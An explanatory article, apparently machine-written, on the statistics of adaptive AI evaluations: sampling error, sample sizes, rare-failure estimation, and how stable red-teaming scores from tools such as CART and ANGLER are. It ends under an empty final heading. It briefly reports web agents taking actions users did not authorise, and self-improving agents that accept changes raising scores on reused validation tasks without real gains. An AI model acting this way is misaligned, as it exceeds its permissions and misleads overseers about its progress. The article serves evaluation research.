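# Adaptive evaluation of AI model behaviour: how stable its scores are and how many rounds and samples it needs

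## What is adaptive evaluation, and what makes its result stable?

To evaluate an AI system, someone gives it inputs, scores what it does and reports a summary such as a failure rate. In a fixed evaluation, the evaluator decides in advance which inputs to use and how many. In an adaptive evaluation, earlier results influence which inputs come next, when testing ends, or which version of the system is tested next. Evaluators work this way to save money, to find failures that a fixed list would miss, and to improve a system while they test it. However, the usual formulas for the error of an average may no longer hold, and a second evaluator might not reproduce a score that looks stable.

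Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a chatbot invents a source when a user asks for one. She writes 15 prompts, three on each of five topics (medicine, law, history, sport and cooking), sends them to the chatbot and marks the answers. The chatbot fails twice on medicine and once on law, so she includes more prompts on those two topics in the next 15. She continues for 19 rounds, 285 prompts in all, and updates the running failure rate after each round. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that runs much the same loop automatically, and plots the system's cumulative failure rate at every fifteenth test up to 285.

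### The parts of an evaluation

An item is one test case, here one prompt, and a rollout is one complete run of the chatbot on one item. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an invented source on one rollout and an honest answer on the next. In its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), Anthropic calls items "tasks" and rollouts "trials", and it runs several trials per task because of this randomness. Results vary much more on some items than on others. In *Bloom*, which presents a tool that generates tests for a chosen behaviour, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) ran each of 50 test scenarios five times. Scenarios that nearly always or nearly never produced the behaviour scored about the same each time, while scores for those in the middle of the scale varied widely.

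The judge that marks a rollout can be a person, code or another language model. Judges add noise to the result. When Gupta and colleagues had model judges mark the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its mark, but GPT-5's marks varied a good deal. The marking scheme also determines what counts as a failure. Bloom's judge gives a mark from 1 to 10, and a rollout counts as showing the behaviour at 7 or above, so a different cut-off would give a different rate for the same conversations.

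A round is one cycle of choosing items, running them, judging them and using the marks to decide what comes next. Round sizes differ between studies, so a number of rounds means little without the round size. The evaluator above puts 15 prompts in a round, while a round of CART contains a single test. The 15-test intervals in CART's plots are only reporting points.

The estimand is the quantity that a score is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two estimands that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. One model can clearly outperform another on the test without clear evidence that it is better on similar questions, because the test's selection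 of questions may have favoured it by chance. For the chatbot, the estimand here is the average failure rate over all requests for a source, with the five topics equally common among users, which is not the mix found in the 285 steered prompts.

### Where earlier results enter

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, defines adaptive evaluation by two decisions: what to test next and when to stop. Research on self-improving systems adds a third decision, how to change the system being tested.

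CART chooses what to test next by Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance following up known weaknesses against checking neglected areas. For each topic, the program counts n tests and f failures, then draws a random number from a beta distribution with parameters f + 1 and n − f + 1. The topic with the highest draw gets the next test. Draws tend to fall near the topic's observed failure rate, and closer to it as n grows. After the evaluator's opening round, the draw would be around 0.6 for medicine (two failures in three tests) and around 0.2 for cooking (none in three), but draws vary enough that cooking would sometimes be chosen. In one 99-round run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the first 12 tests covered every risk category, and 58 of the remaining 87 went to the two weakest.

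Steering of this kind pulls the overall failure rate towards the weakest topics, so the result is a discovery rate, not the prevalence that users would meet. It also biases the measured failure rate of a single topic downwards. If half of all prompts in a topic fail, suppose the evaluator tries one prompt, and tries a second only if the first fails. Half the time she sees a pass and records 0%. A quarter of the time she sees a failure and then a pass and records 50%, and a quarter of the time she sees two failures and records 100%. Her records average 37.5%, below the true rate of 50%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that an early reading that is too high attracts more tests, which pull it back towards the true rate, whereas one that is too low stays uncorrected because the tests go elsewhere.

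Stopping in response to results can push the average upwards. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, calculate this bias for an experimenter who stops at the first positive result. By their formula, if a chatbot fails on 20% of prompts, an evaluator who stops at the first failure will report a failure rate of about 40% on average. She reports 100% if the first failure is on prompt one, 50% if it is on prompt two, and so on. If she instead stops as soon as the score looks good, she makes the chatbot seem safer than it is. Shin and colleagues also show that when steering, stopping and the choice of which topic to report all depend on the data, the net bias can be upward or downward, so no rule of thumb will correct it.

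Developers can also use the results to change the chatbot itself. A developer reads the failures, rewrites the chatbot's instructions, runs the same prompts again and keeps the rewrite if the score improves. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies several sources of error in this process. Picking the best of several rewrites favours one that scored well by chance, and testing over many rounds gives more opportunities to accept a bad one. Both would happen even with new prompts in every round. Reusing prompts adds another problem because each rewrite depends on the same prompts that will be used to judge it. The score can then improve on those prompts but not on others, which statisticians call adaptive overfitting.

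### Sampling error and the confidence interval

The standard measure of uncertainty applies to a test without this feedback. Suppose the evaluator instead draws 100 prompts at random from all requests for a source, runs each once, and sees 20 failures. Another random 100 might have given 17 or 24. Sampling error is the difference between the observed failure rate and the true rate that is due to chance in the draw. The evaluator cannot know its size in any one test, but she can calculate its typical size, called the standard error.

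Score each failure as 1 and each pass as 0, and let p be the true failure rate. A failure lies 1 − p above the average and happens with probability p; a pass lies p below it and happens with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance, or variance, of one result is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). For independent results variances add, so the number of failures in n tests has variance np(1 − p), and the failure rate, which is that number divided by n, has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

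standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Since p is unknown, evaluators use the observed rate to estimate it. With 20 failures in 100 tests, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that evaluators report this figure beside every score.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from 12.2% to 27.8%. If the evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times with new random prompts, about 95 in 100 of her intervals would contain the true rate. The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation is poor in small samples. With no failures in a round of 15, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the chatbot never fails. *Don't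 Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the method below a few hundred data points. For 20 failures in 100, the Wilson score interval, a common alternative, is only slightly different, running from 13.3% to 28.9%.

Independence is the more serious condition. It means that once the true failure rate is known, the outcome of one test doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Even fixed tests often violate it. In DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, many questions concern the same passage, so a model that misreads the passage gets several wrong. Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 for DROP after allowing for this grouping, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula.

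Adaptive choice breaks the condition in a way that grouping alone does not capture. In the steered test, unlike the random one, the answer to prompt 3 influences what prompt 40 will be. An early failure in medicine brings more medical prompts, perhaps close variants of the one that failed, and the model is more likely to fail these too. The results are then no longer 285 separate draws from one population, so the formula gives the wrong figure for how much the score would vary if the evaluator started again. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) notes that adaptive sampling can bias an average and so distort the confidence intervals and significance tests built on it. A larger sample does not correct the wrong mix of topics, so several thousand steered prompts would give a very narrow interval around a number other than the estimand.

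### Convergence, repeatability and fresh data

A score can be stable in three senses. Convergence within a run means the running score changes little as the evaluator adds tests. Repeatability means independent runs of the whole evaluation, including the steering, give similar scores. Agreement with fresh data means the score matches what the same system gets on new items that played no part in any earlier decision and are drawn from the population in the estimand.

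A small calculation shows how much the final score can vary between runs of the same evaluation. Suppose the chatbot's true failure rates are 50% in medicine, 35% in law and 5% in each of the other three topics, which makes 20% over all requests. The evaluator uses a crude form of steering: it sends three prompts per topic in the opening round, then spends all 18 remaining rounds on the topic with the most failures. In run A, the chatbot fails twice on medicine and once on law in the opening round. The other 270 prompts go to medicine, the chatbot fails about 135 of them, and the final score is about 48%. In run B, it fails twice on law and once on medicine, so the other 270 prompts go to law and the final score is about 34%. Outcomes like run B are not unusual, since law has more opening-round failures than medicine in roughly one run in five.

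Both runs started at 20% (three failures in 15) and ended on a plateau, because by then a new round counted for only 5% of the score and typically moved it by less than a point. The ordinary formula gives each final score a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The two intervals do not overlap, and neither contains the 20% that fresh random prompts would give on average. Thompson sampling would make such lock-in rarer, because it keeps returning to topics with few tests, but it would still concentrate on the weak topics.

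The CART curves are flat in this sense. Between 225 and 285 tests, each of seven curves varied by at most 1.5 points, but they levelled off at values from 27.7% to 77.0%, depending on which model served as judge. Zhang and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the curves cannot show how much a second run with the same judge would differ from the first.

Repeated runs of the same evaluation can give very different scores. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same setup 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of tool use, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. They count randomness in the language-model judge among the causes. Some spread is unavoidable. Scores from two independent samples of 100 prompts, each with a standard error of 4 points, will typically differ by 5 or 6 points. Averaging over runs reduces the spread. In *When No Benchmark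 Exists* (2026), a study of safety scores on a 100-point scale, single runs of safe models differed from a ten-run reference by 8.3 points on average, while averages of nine runs differed from it by 0.9 points. Part of that improvement arises because the reference includes the same runs, but an average difference of 8.3 points is large when only one run is available.

Repeated runs can also agree with one another and all be wrong. If a developer has tuned the chatbot on the same 100 prompts for weeks, ten reruns on those prompts may all give a similar low failure rate, while new prompts give a higher one. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, studied agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools and keep any change that raises the score on a reused set of validation tasks. Averaged over three benchmarks and two models, 45.59%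 of the changes accepted under this rule brought no real improvement or made the agent worse. Ordinary sampling noise accounts for some of these mistakes, so the figure does not measure overfitting alone. Reuse also does not always cause much overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found little substantial overfitting across a broad range of competitions. Overfitting did appear in the paper's own stress tests, when research agents could see individual validation examples and were told to raise the validation score aggressively.

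## How many samples does a fixed test need?

The number of prompts a fixed test needs, and the number of times to run each one, depend on what the evaluator wants to find out. With about 200 prompts, she can measure a 10% failure rate to within 4 percentage points. Telling that rate apart from 13% can take nearly 1,800 prompts per model. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures.

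### Prompts and rollouts

Suppose the evaluator draws M prompts at random from all requests for a source and runs each one K times. Every prompt has its own failure probability, pᵢ. Her score for a prompt is the average of K rollouts, so it varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. The pᵢ also vary from prompt to prompt, so a new draw of prompts would have a different average. These two variances add, and averaging over M independent prompts divides their sum by M:

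variance of the score = B/M + W/(MK)

B is the between-prompt variance, the variance of the pᵢ across prompts, and W is the within-prompt variance, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). B and W add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate, so with one rollout per prompt the formula becomes the usual one for the standard error of a proportion.

At a failure rate of 10%, B + W is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Suppose B and W are 0.045 each, as they would be if, for example, the chatbot failed 55% of the time on two prompts in every eleven and never failed on the others. Running 200 prompts once then gives a standard error of √(0.09/200), or 2.1 points. Running the same 200 prompts ten times each takes ten times as many rollouts and only lowers the standard error to 1.6 points. Even unlimited reruns would leave 1.5 points, because they don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompts. If she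 uses the 2,000 rollouts on 2,000 different prompts instead, the standard error falls to 0.7 points.

When new prompts are cheap, it is therefore better to add prompts than to repeat them. Repeats make sense when a prompt is expensive to write or check. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a rollout, the best number of rollouts per prompt, K, for a given budget is √(cW/B), which is three when W = B and c = 9. Miller warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent. An evaluator who did so with 200 prompts run ten times each would report a standard error of 0.7 points instead of 1.6. She should first average the rollouts for each prompt, then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages.

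### Prompts that resemble one another

The 2,000 prompts give the precision of 2,000 samples only if they are independent. If they come in groups of m similar prompts, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect, where ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. Ten rollouts of one prompt are an extreme case. In the example above, ρ is 0.5, so the design effect is 5.5, which accounts for the difference between 0.7 and 1.6 points. Ten rewordings of one request will usually give more information than ten repeats but less than ten new prompts.

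Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school maths problem from a template. Every simulated test had 100 problems. Over repeated draws, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so on the ten-template tests it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

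Grouping matters less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu found that 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random. An evaluator can estimate this loss of precision before running any tasks, by using results from earlier systems. Results from ten such systems predicted the typical change in standard deviation to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

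### Rerunning the same test

Several recent studies rerun a fixed set of tasks many times, which measures the within-prompt part of the variance. In the largest, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two temperatures (which control how randomly a model picks its words). They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, producing 60,000 rollouts. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation of a single run was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

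This spread doesn't include error from the choice of tasks. One combination scored 34.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. For 500 random tasks at that success rate, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, so the choice of tasks must contribute about 1.5 points as well. That is close to the equal split in the chatbot example. Averaging ten runs would cut the run-to-run error to about half a point but leave the error from the choice of tasks unchanged. That error matters only to an evaluator who wants to generalise from these 500 tasks to software repair in general.

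Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores more stable. Standard deviations were 1.0 to 1.8 points at zero and 0.7 to 1.5 points at the recommended settings. Rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences, and one different word early in a rollout can lead an agent to take different actions afterwards. With one scaffold, setting the temperature to zero also lowered the score of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under test and may move variance from within questions to between them, where repeating the questions cannot reduce it.

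*Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (Yuan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much scores can vary when robots controlled by language models are tested with few rollouts. The researchers collected 50 rollouts for each of 54 task variants, 2,700 in all, and scored them from 0 to 100. They then drew smaller samples from this pool 10,000 times. With six rollouts per variant, the average score across the samples was 34.59, the same as for the full pool, but the middle 95% of samples ranged from 30.65 to 38.51. The first six rollouts recorded for each variant gave 36.55. At 50 rollouts per variant the range is zero, but only because every sample is the whole pool. By the usual square-root rule, the score from a new set of 50 per variant would still vary by about 1.5 points either way.

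Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, applied the same idea to safety. The study ran 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, on four models at temperature zero, three times each in a shallow test and 100 times each in a deep one. Broadwater reports that failure rates settle after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, a range read off the curves without a formal test. These rates are averages over the 90 prompts. At 50 samples, the estimate for a single prompt with a 20% failure rate still has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, and another 90 prompts might give a different average.

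The study's main comparison is harder to interpret. Two models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS 20B, scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 in the shallow test but failed on 19.5% and 7.8% of rollouts in the deep one. Part of the gap comes from marking, because some answers that got half credit in the shallow test counted as failures in the deep one. With half credit, the deep results would be about 0.88 and 0.92, still well below the shallow scores. The rest of the gap must come from some difference between the tests other than depth, because more rollouts of the same prompts make an average more precise but do not change its expected value.

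More rollouts per prompt do help reveal which prompts ever fail. A prompt with a 5% failure probability passes three rollouts in a row 86% of the time, but passes 100 in a row less than 1% of the time. In Broadwater's results, the share of prompts with no observed failures was lower in the deep test for every model.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of the chatbot fails more often than the old one, and an increase from 10% to 13% would matter. By convention, she accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and asks for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. She will call the difference real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, which makes 2.8 in total. If each version gets its own random prompts,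 the variances of the two scores add, and 3 points must equal 2.8 standard errors:

n = 2.8² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.13 × 0.87)/0.03² ≈ 1,770

She needs about 1,770 independent prompts for each version, with one rollout per prompt. Smaller differences need many more prompts, because the number grows with the inverse square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11.5% would take about 6,700 prompts per version.

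She can reduce the number of prompts she needs by running both versions on the same prompts and averaging the per-prompt differences. A hard prompt raises the failure rate of both versions, so much of its effect cancels. The reduction depends on how strongly the two versions' failure probabilities are correlated across prompts. If half of each version's variance lies between prompts, she needs about 1,330 shared prompts when the correlation is 0.5 and about 890 when it is perfect.

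Real models often come close to the larger saving. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. Without pairing, the variances of the two models' scores would add, so pairing roughly halves the number of prompts needed. The benchmarks in this study all test whether answers are correct, and the pattern may not hold for tests of behaviour.

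Pairing also makes repetition more useful. It cancels the shared difficulty of the prompts, and most of the remaining noise usually comes from randomness in the answers, which repetition reduces. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions. For two models that each solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to reach statistical significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4. In the chatbot example with a correlation of 0.5, ten rollouts per prompt would reduce the requirement from 1,330 prompts to about 530, but would take four times as many rollouts in total.

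A developer who only wants to compare agents on a fixed set of tasks can plan in whole runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Nine runs are 4,500 rollouts per agent, and 36 runs are 18,000.

### Small tests

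All these calculations rely on the bell-curve approximation, which is poor on small tests. Suppose the chatbot fails on 10% of prompts and the evaluator tests 20. She has a 12% chance of seeing no failures and getting an interval of zero width. If she sees one failure, the interval runs from about −5% to 15%, which includes impossible negative rates. Over many such tests, the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 88% of the time. Nearly all the misses come from tests that had too few failures by chance, so the error tends to make the chatbot look safer than it is.

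*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* tested confidence intervals in simulations with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, normal-approximation intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, also performed poorly. Resampling can't help when a test has no failures, because every resample will have none either.

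The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval both performed well. The Bayesian interval treats all failure rates as equally likely before the test. Afterwards, uncertainty about the rate follows the same beta distribution that CART draws from. With no failures in 20 tests, the Bayesian interval runs from 0.1% to 16%. The paper gives no sample size above which the normal approximation becomes safe, because that depends on the data. There is little reason to use the approximation for a single failure rate, since the other two intervals are just as easy to compute and no worse on large tests.

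### Rare behaviours

Many evaluations of serious misbehaviour find no failures, but the evaluator can still work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be. The upper 95% limit is the rate p at which n tests would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. If no test fails, the limit is about 3% after 100 tests and about 1 in 10,000 after 30,000 tests. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

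In this formula, n counts independent prompts drawn from the population in the estimand. If an evaluator runs 100 prompts 100 times each without a failure, she can't claim an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate for users' requests in general. If the chatbot always failed on 3% of requests, a random sample of 100 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time, so her upper limit is still about 3%. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the same model can have very different tail probabilities under different prompt distributions.

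Repeated rollouts instead measure how often a particular prompt fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely word at each step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the share of requests with at least one failure can only rise as samples accumulate. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each attempt has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 attempts.

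Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate rare failures with fewer samples. They draw answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A failure that is 100 times more likely under the altered model therefore counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The method needs the probabilities that the original model assigns to its words, which outside evaluators often lack. Ordinary rewording of a request could also change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to others.

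### Forecasting from a small sample

An evaluator with 1,000 prompts may want to know about the worst of the next 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's failure probability, even when it is tiny, and extrapolate from how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the far tail takes a simple form for a wide class of distributions. As a result, the highest probability p, plotted as −ln(−ln p), should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit this line to the ten highest values and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

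For example, suppose the most failure-prone prompt in 100 typically has a failure probability of 10⁻³, and the most failure-prone in 1,000 has 10⁻². The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. A straight line on this scale means that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is therefore 10^−1.33, or about 5%, for 10,000 prompts and 10^−0.89, or about 13%, for 100,000.

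To test the method, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 misuse prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were much larger. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts on the same scale had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

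Most of these tests used the probability of one specific output, which the researchers could calculate directly from the model. When they estimated failure probabilities by sampling instead, they needed 100 to 500 outputs per prompt, so a forecast from few prompts may still need many outputs. The forecast also depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the top ten, and the method gives no interval for this uncertainty. Its main assumption is that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who learn from failed attempts would violate this assumption, as would users who find new uses for the model. The study did not test such changes. Its largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries would cover six.

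## When does a running score settle, and does a second run agree?

The running failure rate usually flattens over an adaptive run of a few hundred tests, even if the search is still changing, because each new test counts for less of the average than the one before. When researchers repeated runs with identical settings, the results differed by up to 4 points in one study and up to 12 in a much smaller one. Using a different model to write the tests has changed the result by far more.

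### CART's seven curves

Zhang and colleagues present the flat CART curves described earlier as evidence that the failure rate settles. In all seven runs, GPT-5.5 wrote the tests and Kimi K2.6 was the target, but each run used a different model as judge. The curves moved a lot at first, but their average was 57.73% after 225 tests and 57.83% after 285. Zhang and colleagues conclude that further tests no longer changed the estimate much, and that short runs can mislead.

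The table gives each run's final failure rate and the range it covered over the last five checkpoints, from 225 to 285 tests. For comparison, the last column gives the average range expected if every test in the run were independent and had the same chance of failing.

| Judge | Failure rate after 285 tests | Range from 225 to 285 tests (points) | Average range from chance alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
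| Claude | 27.7% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| GLM | 41.7% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT | 51.0% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi | 66.0% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Grok | 67.7% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek | 73.7% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini | 77.0% | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The observed ranges are about what chance would produce, or slightly smaller. Any series of 285 pass-or-fail results with a steady failure rate would have looked this flat.

### Why a cumulative average flattens

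Let Mₘ be the failure rate after m tests and Mₙ the rate after n tests, where n is larger. Mₙ is a weighted average of Mₘ and L, the failure rate in the tests between the two checkpoints. Rearranging gives

Mₙ − Mₘ = (1 − m/n)(L − Mₘ)

When a run grows from 225 to 285 tests, the factor 1 − m/n is 60/285, or 0.21. If the last 60 tests failed 7 points more often than the first 225, the curve would rise by only 1.5 points.

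The same equation shows how much movement to expect from chance. For independent tests with failure probability p, L has variance p(1 − p)/(n − m) and Mₘ has variance p(1 − p)/m. Adding these and multiplying by the square of the factor gives

variance of the change = p(1 − p)(1/m − 1/n)

At CART's average failure rate of 57.8%, the change in the running score has a standard deviation of 11.4 points from 15 to 75 tests, but only 1.5 points from 225 to 285, although both steps add 60 tests. Chance alone is therefore enough to explain both the early swings and the later stability.

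The uncertainty about the failure rate is larger than these late movements suggest. After 285 independent tests the standard error is 2.9 points, so the 95% interval extends 5.7 points to either side. A curve can stay within 1.5 points for 60 tests and still be 5 points away from the rate a much longer run would give. Stopping because the curve looks flat also makes the sample size depend on the results, so a formal stopping rule is needed.

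The average of the seven curves moved by only 0.10 points. This is less impressive than it seems, because chance would typically move an average of seven independent curves by only about half a point, and by 0.10 points or less about one time in seven.

### What separate batches reveal

Suppose a search keeps finding better tests, so that the failure rate in successive batches of 15 tests climbs steadily from 51.5% to 64.1%. The cumulative rate would be 56.4% after 225 tests and 57.8% after 285. It would vary by only 1.4 points over the last five checkpoints, so this search would look as settled as the others on CART's plot. Yet the failure rate in the latest batch would be about 6 points above the cumulative rate, and the rate in the next batch would probably be higher still.

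A plot of the separate batches would show the climb. Readers can recover the batches from the cumulative figures by multiplying each rate by its number of tests and subtracting neighbouring totals. For CART, the two published averages imply that about 58.2% of the last 60 tests failed, compared with 57.7% of the first 225. This is better evidence of stability than the flat curves, although the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points even with all seven runs combined. In any single run, the late rate could have differed from the earlier one by up to 7 points without contradicting the reported range.

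One batch of 15 is too noisy to interpret alone, because its standard error at these rates is about 13 points. Blocks of 60 reduce this to about 6 points and still leave four or five blocks to compare. Listing how many tests each topic received in each block also helps, because the overall rate can stay level while a search moves tests towards weaker topics, if the model also starts to fail less often on those topics.

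Scores can also differ greatly between parts of the same run. In the 99-round CART run, the target passed all 12 tests in the opening survey. The first non-zero risk score came at round 13, in the cascading hallucination category, where a system treats an earlier falsehood as true and builds on it. Risk scores later reached as high as 4.37 out of 5.

The running failure rate stayed at zero for the first 12 rounds. That was weak evidence of safety, because each category had been tested only once. If two categories fail half the time and the other ten never fail, there is a one in four chance that all 12 tests pass. The 12 passes also lower the cumulative rate for the rest of the run. If 40% of the later tests failed, the cumulative rate after 99 rounds would be 35%.

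### Three full runs of ANGLER

Early results can send CART's search down different paths, as in the earlier example of runs A and B. After one pass in each of 12 categories, CART's Thompson sampling gives each category a 1 in 12 chance of being tested next. If the next test is a failure, its category's chance rises to about 1 in 5, so the search favours whichever category has the first failure. CART was run only once per combination of models, so its results cannot show whether such differences between runs fade or persist.

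Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did repeat a complete adaptive evaluation in *ANGLER*. They tested whether web agents, which are models that operate websites for a user, would take actions the user had not authorised. The study covered eight models and nine simulated websites, with 100 rollouts for each combination. A program checked the website's final state, so no model judge added noise. In the adaptive version, the outcomes of earlier rollouts influenced how later tests were built and which ones ran. A non-adaptive baseline used the same tasks and picked valid tests at random.

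The running scores became much steadier after about 75 rollouts per website, which Huang and colleagues suggest as a practical minimum. The curves are averages over nine websites, so this minimum amounts to 675 rollouts per model. Huang and colleagues chose it by looking at the curves, which flatten for the same reason as CART's. At a failure rate of 15%, chance would typically move the average by only 0.7 points between 675 rollouts and the full 900. A single website's score after 75 rollouts still has a standard error of about 4 points.

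Comparing the first and second halves of the runs is more informative. In the first 50 rollouts per website and model, 3,600 in all, the adaptive tests produced 713 failures. In the second 3,600 they produced 753, so the failure rate rose from 19.8% to 20.9%, a difference about as large as its standard error. The baseline produced 545 and then 552 failures, or about 15% in each half, so most of the adaptive advantage was already present in the first half. A constant difference between two failure rates would also widen the gap between the cumulative counts as rollouts accumulate, so the widening that Huang and colleagues point out does not by itself support their inference that feedback becomes increasingly useful.

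To measure repeatability, Huang and colleagues ran the whole adaptive evaluation three times on one model, Qwen3-VL, with the same tasks and settings but fresh randomness in how the tests were written and chosen. The failure rates were 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%, with a mean of 12.6% and a standard deviation of 1.8 points. They interpret this spread as limited sensitivity to randomness.

For 900 independent rollouts, the ordinary formula predicts a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The extra spread across the three runs might come from the adaptive search, but chance alone would produce a spread this large about 6% of the time. Three runs are also too few to estimate the true standard deviation precisely. If results follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for it runs from about 1 point to nearly 12.

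### Which of ANGLER's differences survive

The spread between runs matters because the differences the study reports for Qwen3-VL are small. The baseline scored 11.6%. Huang and colleagues also ran three versions of the adaptive program, each without one component. The failure rate was 10.3% without learned selection among candidate tests, 11.3% without feedback from earlier rollouts and 12.0% without newly generated variants. They compared all four results with 14.6%, the highest result from the three full runs, which came from the first run.

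Using the three-run mean of 12.6% reduces the advantage over the baseline from 3.0 points to 1.0, and the apparent contributions of the three components from 4.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points to 2.3, 1.3 and 0.6. The third full run scored below the baseline. The baseline and the reduced versions had only one run each, and none of these differences reaches 1.96 standard errors, even by the ordinary formula. The Qwen3-VL results therefore do not establish that the adaptive program beats random choice on this model, or that any one component helps.

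The result for all eight models together is much stronger. On average, adaptive testing raised the failure rate from 15.2% to 20.4%, and the rate went up for every model. Even if each model's score varied between runs by 1.7 times the ordinary standard error, as Qwen3-VL's did, the average increase would be about five standard errors. The individual increases for GPT-4o (25.4% to 41.2%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (8.0% to 15.2%) would also stand out from the noise. The other six models' failure rates rose by between 0.6 and 6.2 points, too little to be convincing from one run each.

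ANGLER chooses the user's task without regard to earlier outcomes and adapts only the test built around that task, which removes one possible source of disagreement between runs. CART adapts the test and also steers towards weak topics, so its runs could differ more from one another.

### Other repeated runs

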